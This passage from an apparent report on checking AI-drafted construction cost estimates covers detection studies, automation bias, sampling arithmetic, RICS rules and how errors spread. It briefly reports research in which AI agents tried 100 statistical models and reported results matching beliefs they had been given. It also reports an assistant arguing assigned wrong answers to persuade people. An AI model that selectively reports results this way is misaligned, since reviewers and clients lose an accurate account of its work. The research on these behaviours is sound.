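| Sum leaves out the allowance row | −5.7% | 6% |
| Overhead and profit added twice | +20% | 25% |
| Steel priced as concrete | −30% | 50% |

When a firm checks an estimate's total against its past estimates, it queries an estimate with a missing allowance row hardly more often than a correct one, though it would always query one with a slipped decimal point. Comparing smaller parts of the estimate, such as steel per cubic metre of concrete, works better where those ratios vary less between jobs. If the firm has always left out the same item, its past estimates will have the same omission and the comparison won't reveal it, so the firm should compare against the final costs of past jobs instead.

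### A second model's review

A second model can check the whole document and flag a doubtful formula or assumption, which the other checks cannot do. Most evidence on how well this works comes from planted-error studies, in which researchers put known mistakes into a document and count how many a checker finds. Several of these studies use research papers, which contain arguments and statistics but no takeoffs or price lists, so their detection rates are only a rough guide to how many errors a checker would find in an estimate.

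Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, December 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and a second GPT-5 step to remove false alarms. People reviewed 316 of the system's flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The system found 60% of 90 planted errors, with rates ranging from 67% for errors in formulas to 54% for wrong cross-references. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, November 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. A dash in the table means that the study did not measure the figure.

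| Study | Best single system found | All systems together found | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, AI papers | 60% | – | 17% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 72% | 83% | – |
| Litvak, psychology | 71% | 93% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 71% | – | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81% | – | 13% |

The weakest system in Litvak's test found 30 errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An estimate that omits a whole trade has the same kind of error, even though nothing on the page is wrong.

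Pooling the systems produces many comments, some of which may be false alarms. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates, and nobody checked how many were right. When Nguyen and colleagues opened their reviewer to the public, false alarms were the most common reason users voted a comment down.

The studies disagree about how well models find numerical errors, which matter most for estimates. Nguyen and colleagues' best system found 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers but 83% of false claims. The best systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test found 91% of numerical errors, but many of those were contradictions, such as percentages adding up to more than 100%, which a model can find by comparing two places in the paper. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the models without extended reasoning, which may explain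 part of the difference. An isolated wrong quantity in an estimate contradicts nothing else, so 47% is probably the better guide.

### Models that check financial statements

FinVerBench tests figures closer to those in professional work. Besides rule-based checks, Panda tested fourteen models on 43 correct sets of accounts and 62 with a planted error. Nine models flagged 95% to 100% of the correct accounts. Seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every document, so their flags did not distinguish correct accounts from incorrect ones.

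The arithmetic behind these alarms was usually right. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was items that the simplified statement left out. The prompt probably encouraged the mistake, because it listed relationships to check without a note that some items might be missing. A model reviewing a summary estimate can make the same mistake if the summary omits small lines.

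Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, finding all 62 errors with no false alarms. Some of its success came from a flaw in the test. For example, raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out among figures in whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors, still with no false alarms. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged everything, so a firm has to repeat such a test whenever it changes models.

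He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese. GPT-4o, the best of several older models, found 52% to 79% of the errors, depending on the type, but only 28% to 43% of its flags were right. GPT-4o had also written the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

### Reviewers that spoil correct figures

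Some systems let the reviewer replace a figure it disagrees with. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, counted how often this helps and how often it harms. They generated 896 small tables of forecasts and actual values and asked a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, to pick a statistic, such as the average error, from four options. The same model then reviewed the answers under different instructions. In a second experiment, larger models reviewed answers by Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the outcomes for the 512 generated tables kept for the final test and for the 1,000 questions.

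| Reviewer | Correct before | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables: told to recalculate | 154 of 512 | 79 | 65 | 168 |
| Tables: told to check the definition | 154 of 512 | 49 | 35 | 168 |
| Questions: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 786 of 1,000 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| Questions: GPT-5.4 mini | 786 of 1,000 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The small model was barely better than guessing, which would give 128 correct tables, so its results are weak evidence about current models. The question results are more relevant. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini answered the same number of questions correctly on their own, but when they acted as reviewers, one lowered the score and the other raised it. A model's own accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a reviewer.

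The value of a review also depends on how accurate the draft is. GPT-5.4 mini repaired 43% of the wrong answers and spoiled 8% of the correct ones. If those rates stayed the same for a better draft with 5% of its answers wrong, the reviewer would repair about 22 answers in a thousand and spoil 80. It would spoil more answers than it repaired whenever fewer than about 16% were wrong. It is safer to have the reviewer flag figures, then settle them by recalculating or checking the source.

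### What a second checker adds

If one checker finds 60% of errors, it misses 40%. Two independent checkers of this kind both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

0.16 + 0.24 × ρ

| Correlation between misses | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors both miss | 16% | 21% | 26% | 30% | 40% |

Litvak's results show that real checkers are far from independent. If they were independent, multiplying the miss rates of the eleven systems would give the share of errors that all of them miss, about 0.015 in 100. They all missed seven. Some errors are hard for every system, and adding more checkers does not help with those.

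Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared errors more often, as did models from the same company. As a result, a model used as a judge tends to accept errors that it would make itself. Those models are now old, but results from 2026 are similar. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. By the formula used earlier for related building projects, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

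Pairwise correlations can understate the risk that all the models in a large panel fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, across 67 models, all the models failed together in open-ended mathematics and coding 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as expected from those correlations.

Using models from several companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes confident errors shared by GPT and Claude models, though on only 46 questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which. Pooling worked better in Litvak's study because a flag points to a passage that someone can check,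 while a vote only counts the models' answers.

Bui and Mai give an extreme case of misleading agreement. In a study of electricity demand forecasts for Singapore, they compared keeping the forecast error quoted in a model's report with copying the latest result from the notebook where the model had run its calculation. The two figures agreed in 43 of 48 reports, but in 35 of those 43 they were wrong. Both came from the same model's choice of calculation, so comparing them could not reveal a wrong choice, but recalculating from the original measurements did.

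### False alarms when errors are rare

The share of flags that are right depends on how many errors there are to find. If q is the share of lines that are wrong, r the share of wrong lines that the checker flags and f the share of correct lines that it flags, the precision is:

q × r / (q × r + (1 − q) × f)

The table applies this to a 500-line estimate, with a checker that flags 60% of the wrong lines and 5% of the correct ones.

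| Lines that are wrong | Errors found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (20%) | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 25 (5%) | 15 | 24 | 39% |
| 5 (1%) | 3 | 25 | 11% |
| 1 (0.2%) | 0.6 | 25 | 2% |

Every row uses the same checker. Bianchi and colleagues measured 83% precision on papers that the checker had already flagged for a potentially serious mistake, so precision would probably be lower on cleaner documents.

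If five lines are wrong, accepting a flag from either of two independent checkers would find about four of the errors and raise 48 false alarms. Requiring both to agree would leave about one false alarm but find fewer than two errors. Requiring agreement does not reduce false alarms if the checkers all raise the same ones. In FinVerBench, seven models flagged every correct set of accounts, so requiring those seven to agree would not have removed any of these false alarms.

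When drafts are very accurate, review may not be worth its cost. Lijo found no mistakes in 140 of Haiku's briefs apart from the planted errors. Having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone and took 3.2 times as long, but corrected nothing. If the drafts are independent, 140 clean ones give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2.1%, which is less than the 4.5% at which a full check paid for itself. Before a firm can justify checking less, it has to check about 3/q drafts and find no errors to show with the same confidence that the error rate is below q. That is 67 drafts for 4.5% and 600 for 0.5%.

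## Checking by people

When software or a second model flags a figure, a person usually decides whether the flag is right. A person also has to look for omitted items. People miss errors too, especially when they have already seen the model's answer. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 involve medical images, company reports and data analyses rather than construction takeoffs, so they are a better guide to how reviewers behave than to how many errors an estimator would catch.

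### Three ways to cross-check an estimate

In an independent estimate, a second person works from the drawings without seeing the first result, and then the two compare answers. In a line-by-line review, the reviewer checks each figure against its source. A plausibility check compares the total, or a ratio such as cost per square metre, with similar finished projects.

Suppose a model prices the first section's floor slab but leaves out the $800 allowance for pipe openings, so the total falls from $18,480 to $17,424. A line-by-line review would miss the omission because every remaining line is correct. A plausibility check would miss it too if the firm's recent slabs cost between $85 and $100 per square metre, since this one now costs $87. A second estimator who prepares a separate list is likely to include the allowance and ask why the first list lacks it.

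An independent estimate is also the slowest check. For *AI integration in construction cost estimation*, Chau, Wang and Seni (2026) interviewed 12 estimators from eight US cost consultancies and general contractors. The paper describes a "verification paradox", in which estimators redo the takeoff by hand to validate the AI's version and lose the time it saved. The estimators' priorities included tools that signal how reliable each output is. Twelve interviews can't show how common the paradox is. Estimators can reduce this problem by redoing only the measurements that many lines depend on, such as the slab's thickness, which affects the concrete, the formwork and possibly the steel.

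### Why the reviewer should not see the figure first

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made eight numerical estimates and saw an anchor either before or after the background information. On a scale where 0 means staying at the anchor and 1 means reaching the true value, they averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second.

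The model's total for the slab is $14,520 because it uses a delivery-only concrete price. The correct total is $18,480. If the same effect held here, a reviewer who saw the model's total before reading the drawings would settle at about $16,500, and one who read the drawings first would settle at about $17,200. These figures only illustrate the effect, since the participants were not pricing slabs. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the paper's effect size of 0.52 is smaller than the 0.79 implied by its averages and standard deviations.

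Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who accepts a wrong quantity makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a missing trade makes an error of omission. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of aviation, medical and military systems that attributed automation bias to how people divide limited attention.

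According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on a machine if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations can make people rely on it more, and they reduce over-reliance only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task. A marked-up drawing that shows which walls the model measured would probably make a takeoff easy enough to check, but a paragraph of reasoning would not.

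Whether the person or the AI gives an opinion first may matter less when the AI is usually right. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In another experiment the paper describes, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

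### Experts estimating a percentage

The experiment closest to reviewing a figure comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was an image-recognition model, not a language model. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Each expert did half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

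| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The AI reduced the average error, but it did less well on the decision that depends on the percentage of tumour cells. A common genetic test needs at least 25%, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

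The 38 spoiled answers are 7% of all assessments, in line with the 6% to 11% that an older review found across medical specialties. The share is low partly because the total includes the many images on which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The time limit made these errors larger but no more frequent. There were 19 in each condition, with an average error of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it.

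More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience. Experts with over 15 years would therefore score about 0.18 lower than those with under five, though only two participants were in that lowest band. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is no evidence that a figure is right.

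Giving the AI's figure about half the weight is sensible when the two sources are independent and equally good. People usually give another person's advice only about 30%. But averaging is a poor way to settle a quantity takeoff. If the estimator measures 30 cubic metres of concrete and the model reports 40, the correct volume is very unlikely to be 35. One of them has probably misread the drawing, and the reviewer should find out which.

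### Checking figures copied from documents

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people check figures against their source. In the study, 2,784 online workers in the United States compared suggested carbon dioxide figures with tables in company reports. The suggestions appeared to come from an AI, but the researchers controlled which were wrong. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than people who favoured it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did.

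A firm can apply the first result by having one person flag doubtful lines and another remeasure them. Reviewers who must remeasure every line they flag have a reason to flag fewer.

Convenient drafts also discourage editing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people tested AI systems and reported the problems they found. When a tool drafted the reports, they submitted 150 of 160 unchanged. The drafts may have been good, so this figure measures effort, not missed errors.

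*PaperAnchor* (2026) included a small test of how many errors a human checker missed. AI agents had added or changed 1,192 numbers in 40 drafts, and two Claude models audited a random sample of 300 against the raw data. They agreed that 13 were wrong. A human checker then recalculated 122 of the 300 from the raw files, including all 13, and passed six of the 13 as correct. For three of those six, the checker had relied on written entries in a results file instead of the data.

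The checker labelled 13 numbers as wrong in all, so about six were ones the two models had not jointly rejected. Recalculation by software caught 11 of the 13, and a Claude Sonnet checking agent, tested as an alternative to the software, caught two. The comparison favours the software, because the 122 numbers included every correct one it had flagged. One checker is far too few to give a general catch rate, but the result suggests that people and models find different errors, which is a good reason to use both.

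### Whether reviewers learn which models to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn from experience how far to trust a model. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. Some assistants had always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. In some experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded them.

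| Assistant's record | With correct answers shown | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not learn to distrust an assistant that was wrong every time. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in that condition, so the difference between 38% and 48% does not mean that people preferred the one that was always wrong. The questions were hard (a separate group of students averaged 47% on two-option items), so participants often had little knowledge to weigh against the assistant's argument. An estimator checking a familiar kind of building would know more.

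In one experiment with feedback, people also followed AI advisers more often than human ones, 83% of the time against 65%.

In project work, the final cost may not be known until years after the review, and nobody may ever trace an overrun to a particular line. Reviewers of estimates therefore tend to get little feedback on their checks. A firm can provide feedback by planting a few known errors in practice estimates and telling each reviewer afterwards which ones they missed.

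### Evidence that experts resist bad advice

Not all studies find strong automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks and no knowledge of them. The four that didn't find it, and the three with the weakest evidence for it, tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs.

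People also reject correct advice, and in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) they did so more often than they accepted incorrect advice, both at the US Military Academy at West Point and among the general public. One group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. The experiment did not test whether people overlook what a system fails to mention, which is the more serious risk in a takeoff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

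A professional who signs the estimate probably checks it more carefully than an online worker would. But Rosbach and colleagues' participants were also experts doing a familiar task, and the AI still pulled their estimates towards its own.

### Agreeing on whether an analysis is sound

Some figures have no single correct source to check. An estimate of a company's value, for example, depends on which rivals the analyst compares it with, and reviewers can disagree about whether the choice is acceptable.

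In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave pairs of AI agents the same public data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. The agents' conclusions tended to match the beliefs they had been given, although nobody had told them to aim for a particular result.

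Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of these analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that AI had produced them. They read a summary of the method and decided whether it had an error serious enough to make the result untrustworthy. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 analyses (78%), and the average reviewer passed 69%.

The reviewers agreed only weakly with one another. Their agreement, corrected for chance using Gwet's AC1, was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. That score and the 69% pass rate imply that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Reviewers who passed 69% of analyses at random would agree 57% of the time, and a majority of three would pass 77% of analyses, almost exactly the share that did pass. Many of the analyses may have been equally defensible, in which case careful reviewers would have had little basis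 for agreeing.

An AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 70% of the analyses. A majority of three is steadier than any one reviewer, so this agreement rate doesn't show that the AI judges better than a person does.

One reviewer's approval of a valuation or forecast is weak evidence that the method was the best available. If an agent runs 100 analyses and reports one, the reviewer doesn't see the other 99. A client learns more by asking for the results under other reasonable assumptions, because they show how far the figure depends on the analyst's choices.

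### How long checking pays

Lijo also gives a formula for how long a person should check. It assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that the chance of finding it rises with checking time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If κ is the average time needed to find an error, R the time to repair it, c the time lost later if nobody finds it, and q the share of drafts with an error, the best checking time V is:

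V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R)

When q is below q₀, checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and c at 600 minutes, which gives a q₀ of 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors left after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

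The last column implies that a more accurate model shortens the check but does not reduce the errors in the finished work until the model is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors quicker to find, for instance by linking each quantity to its drawing, does reduce them.

Trusting drafts too much wastes more time than trusting them too little. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes 1% do. The reviewer checks each draft for less than a minute, which saves 11.5 minutes per draft but lets 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. The firm loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft, counting later repairs. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes per draft.

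Nobody has tested this formula on people, and real estimates often contain several errors. Lijo does cite an experiment that gave consultants a task chosen to be just beyond what the model did well. Those who used the model finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who didn't. Over-trust would explain that result, but so would low stakes, which give even a well-informed person little reason to check.

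### Which lines to check

A reviewer without time for every line has to choose a sample. If 2 lines out of 200 are wrong and the reviewer checks n lines at random, the chance of including at least one of the wrong ones is:

1 − (200 − n)(199 − n) / (200 × 199)

| Lines checked | Finds at least one error | Finds both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 1% |
| 50 | 44% | 6% |
| 100 | 75% | 25% |
| 150 | 94% | 56% |

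If 2 of the 200 lines are wrong, a reviewer must check 155 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong line in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the chance with 20 lines falls from 19% to about 10%. A clean sample of 20 shows, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about 26 of the 200 lines are wrong.

Reviewers usually start with the largest items. Suppose an estimate has 200 lines totaling $1 million, and the 20 largest make up $700,000. Checking those 20 covers 70% of the money, while checking 20 random lines covers 10% on average. A 30% error in one of the 20 largest lines changes the total by $10,500 on average, compared with $500 for one of the other 180.

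When a reviewer starts with the largest lines, a misplaced decimal point that turns $40,000 into $4,000 can move a line so far down the list that the reviewer never reaches it, and a missing line isn't on the list at all. Ranking the work by what it should cost, based on a similar finished job, avoids both problems. A few random lines are still worth checking, because they give a rough error rate for the rest.

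The sample should also reflect how the model built the estimate, since an error in a copied formula can affect every line that uses it. If 200 lines use eight formulas, the reviewer can check all eight formulas in the time it takes to check eight lines. The quantities and prices still need their own sample, because each can be wrong separately. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of spreadsheet disasters, warns that hidden structure is harder to inspect when people use formulas they did not write or understand.

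Model flags can also direct reviewers' time. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated reviews of US food-assistance payments. Ranking cases by risk and having staff search them for errors cost about seven times as much as combining the ranking with AI flags that pointed to specific discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood assumed that staff would catch 50% of errors in an open search and 80% of flagged errors. The AI could flag only errors visible in the documents, so it could not detect income that an applicant never reported.

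### What finance staff and executives report

Two commercial surveys from 2026 asked whether errors from AI had already got past reviewers. Both sponsors sell software that addresses the problem.

| Survey | Sponsor's product | Who answered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macabacus, September | Tools for building and checking financial models and documents | Its own users; it does not give the number of replies | 62% believe an AI error reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year |
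| Workiva, August | Financial reporting software | 2,272 professionals, including 847 senior executives | 26% of executives say internal audits found AI errors that had reached outside audiences or the board |

The title of Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026) overstates the result, because the question also covered errors that reached decision-makers inside the firm. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 46% of that 62% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". They make up about 29% of all respondents, which leaves about 33% who may have had a particular error in mind. Macabacus surveyed its base of 75,000 users, but that figure is not the number who answered.

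Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) is somewhat stronger evidence because the executives were reporting what audits had found. But firms that audit more thoroughly will find more errors, so reporting errors can be a sign of better checking.

Neither percentage is an error rate. A firm would answer "yes" whether it had sent out one wrong figure in a thousand documents or one in every two, and a misspelled name might count the same as a wrong valuation. To measure the rate, someone would have to recalculate a random sample of finished work, as the human checker in *PaperAnchor* did for drafts.

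The surveys are more useful on how people view checking. Randall reports that 85% of Macabacus's respondents spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before a client sees them. AI had made 43% of analysts and associates more confident in their work, but only 29% of the senior staff who review it. In Workiva's survey, by contrast, senior people were more trusting than practitioners. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output that no person had reviewed, compared with 76% of practitioners.

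### What the surveyors' professional body requires

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) regulates surveyors worldwide, including many who prepare construction cost estimates. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the RICS rules on AI, which took effect on 9 March 2026. Members must follow them whenever an AI output has a material impact on their service, for example when it makes up a significant part of an opinion. An AI takeoff that determines a client's budget would almost certainly have a material impact.

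A surveyor has to decide whether such an output is reliable and record the decision in writing. The record must cover:

- the assumptions made
- the main concerns about reliability and the reason for each
- whether anything could reduce each concern
- the effect of the concerns on the output as a whole, and whether it is fit for its purpose

A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the record and accept responsibility for using the output. If the surveyor decides the output isn't fit for purpose, the client must receive that conclusion and the reasoning in writing.

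RICS does not require firms that produce many outputs automatically to record a decision on each one. They must check random samples at regular intervals and remain accountable for every output. RICS sets no sample size and no minimum accuracy. A firm could therefore comply by checking 20 of 200 automated valuations, but if two of the 200 were wrong, the sample would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Random samples are better for tracking whether a system is getting worse than for making sure that a particular client's figure is right.

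The firm must also tell clients in writing, before the work starts, when and why it will use AI. The contract must explain how clients can contest that use, seek redress and, if the firm allows it, opt out. RICS considers the standard in disciplinary cases and expects courts to do the same.

RICS leaves the method of checking to the surveyor's judgement, so a surveyor may read the model's figure before making their own estimate. A careful record for the floor slab might state that the surveyor measured its area and thickness from the drawing before opening the model's takeoff. It might add that the concrete rate came from the model with no supplier or date, and that the estimate should not be used for a fixed-price bid until a supplier confirms the rate.

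## How an error spreads into later decisions

A supplier can confirm the concrete rate for a slab without knowing whether the estimate has the right thickness. If the thickness is wrong and nobody notices, the mistake carries over from the estimate into a bid, a budget and an order for materials. The people who receive those documents often don't have the drawing that would show the mistake.

### One wrong thickness, from takeoff to order

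Suppose a model reads the thickness of the first section's floor slab as 100 millimetres instead of 150. The table shows how this mistake affects later decisions, assuming the client sets the budget by adding 10% to the bid for fees and permits.

| Step | Correct figure | With the wrong thickness | What a correction takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 30 m³ of concrete | 20 m³ | Remeasuring one dimension |
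| Direct cost | $14,000 | $9,600 | Recalculating the sheet |
| Contingency | $1,680 | $1,152 | Recalculating the sheet |
| Bid | $18,480 | $12,672 | Amending or withdrawing the bid, if the rules allow it |
| Client's budget | $20,328 | $13,939 | Asking for more money |
| Order | 30 m³ of concrete | 20 m³ | A second delivery, or a new slab |

Overhead, profit and contingency are percentages, so each dollar missing from the direct cost takes $1.32 off the bid. The error also shrinks the contingency, leaving only $1,152 to cover a $5,280 shortfall in the base estimate.

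If the firm priced this slab alone, a check against past jobs would catch the error, because $63 per square metre is well below the $85 to $100 of its recent slabs. In a $3 million building, the same error changes the total by 0.2%, so a check on the total would miss it.

Correcting the error takes a few minutes if it is caught before the bid goes out. The error first becomes expensive when the contractor signs a fixed-price contract. The contractor then receives $12,672 for work that costs $14,000 in labour and materials, and loses $1,328 before paying any overhead. If the contract pays actual costs instead, the client has to cover the shortfall, about $6,400 on this budget.

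The contractor's loss jumps a second time when the concrete hardens. If the crew builds the formwork from the drawing, the concrete runs out two-thirds of the way through the pour and someone has to call for another truck. If they build it from the estimate, the formwork matches the order, and they may pour a slab that is too thin. Breaking it out for, say, $3,000 and pouring it again would raise the loss to about $13,900, more than ten times the loss at signing.

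An error in the other direction usually goes unnoticed. If a model reads the slab as 200 millimetres thick, the bid comes to $24,288 and probably loses, and the firm may never learn why.

### Which errors cancel in a total

The product rule gives the chance that at least one line of a long estimate is wrong. A client cares more about how far off the total is, which depends on whether the errors in different lines are related.

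Take n lines of equal size, each with a standard deviation of σ as a share of its own cost, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two lines. The variance of the sum has n terms for the lines themselves and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the total, as a share of the total:

σ_total = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

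This formula gives the 2% and 11% in the earlier example of 100 equal items. The table adds other cases, all with a σ of 20%.

| Lines | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 12.2% | 20% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 11.0% | 20% |

A more detailed breakdown keeps making the total more certain only if the errors are independent. Even a slight correlation between them soon stops the improvement, because the total's relative uncertainty cannot fall below σ√ρ, where σ is the relative uncertainty of each item and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

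The limit is easier to understand if each line's error is split into a part that all lines share and a part of its own. With a σ of 20% and a ρ of 0.3, the shared part has a standard deviation of 11.0% and the separate part 16.7%. As more lines are added, the separate parts average out, but the shared part remains. For example, a price list that is three years old makes every line too low by a similar percentage, however many lines there are.

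Errors in real estimates also cancel less than the formula suggests because the lines differ in size. In the earlier $1 million estimate, for example, 20 of the 200 lines make up $700,000, and the other 180 make up the rest. If the errors are independent and the lines within each group are equal in size, the total is uncertain by 3.2%, about the same as with 40 equal lines, compared with 1.4% for 200 equal lines.

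The contingency a firm needs depends on whether the errors are independent or correlated. Suppose the final cost follows a bell curve centred on the base estimate, and the firm wants an 80% chance of staying within budget. For a $1 million estimate with 100 equal lines, it needs a contingency of about $17,000 if the errors are independent and about $93,000 if their correlation is 0.3. A firm that assumes independence when the correlation is 0.3 will exceed its budget 44% of the time instead of 20%.

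### One model behind every line

When one model prices a whole estimate, much of the error is likely to be shared across lines. The model may take all its prices from the same period of its training text, apply one misread scale to every sheet, or interpret the brief in a way that changes dozens of lines, such as by assuming that an existing heating system will be kept. A team of people also shares some errors, for instance when everyone uses the same price book, but if it gets separate quotations from a steel supplier and an electrician, the errors in those prices are less closely linked.

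A firm can reduce the uncertainty in a total by verifying the lines that matter most. In the $1 million estimate with 20 large lines, a σ of 20% and a ρ of 0.3 leave the total uncertain by about 11.3%. If remeasured quantities and firm quotations made those 20 lines exact, the uncertainty would fall to about 3.3%, because the model's shared error would affect only the remaining $300,000.

Using a different model for each trade helps less than it may seem. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, which suggests that the models' errors would still be related. In the ten-year daily financial model, seven agents gave the same wrong answer to one question.

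### The same model behind every bid

Clients often use several bids to check the price, reasoning that five contractors are unlikely to make the same mistake. The check works only if the contractors estimate separately.

Suppose five contractors bid for a job that would cost each of them the same, and the error in each contractor's estimate has a standard deviation of 10%. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the contractors all use the same model with its default prices.

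| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the bids around their average | 10% | 4.5% |
| Standard deviation of the error in the average bid | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| Average shortfall of the lowest bid | 11.6% | 5.2% |

The bids with shared errors lie much closer together, and their average is twice as far from the true cost. A client who takes close bids as confirmation will therefore have more confidence in the less informative bids. Asking each bidder where its quantities and prices came from would help the client tell whether the bids are close because they share a source.

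### Why the lowest bid is usually too low

The last row of that table shows what economists call the winner's curse. Even if every contractor's estimate is unbiased, the client picks the lowest, which is more likely to be an underestimate. With independent errors of 10%, the average shortfall grows with the number of bidders.

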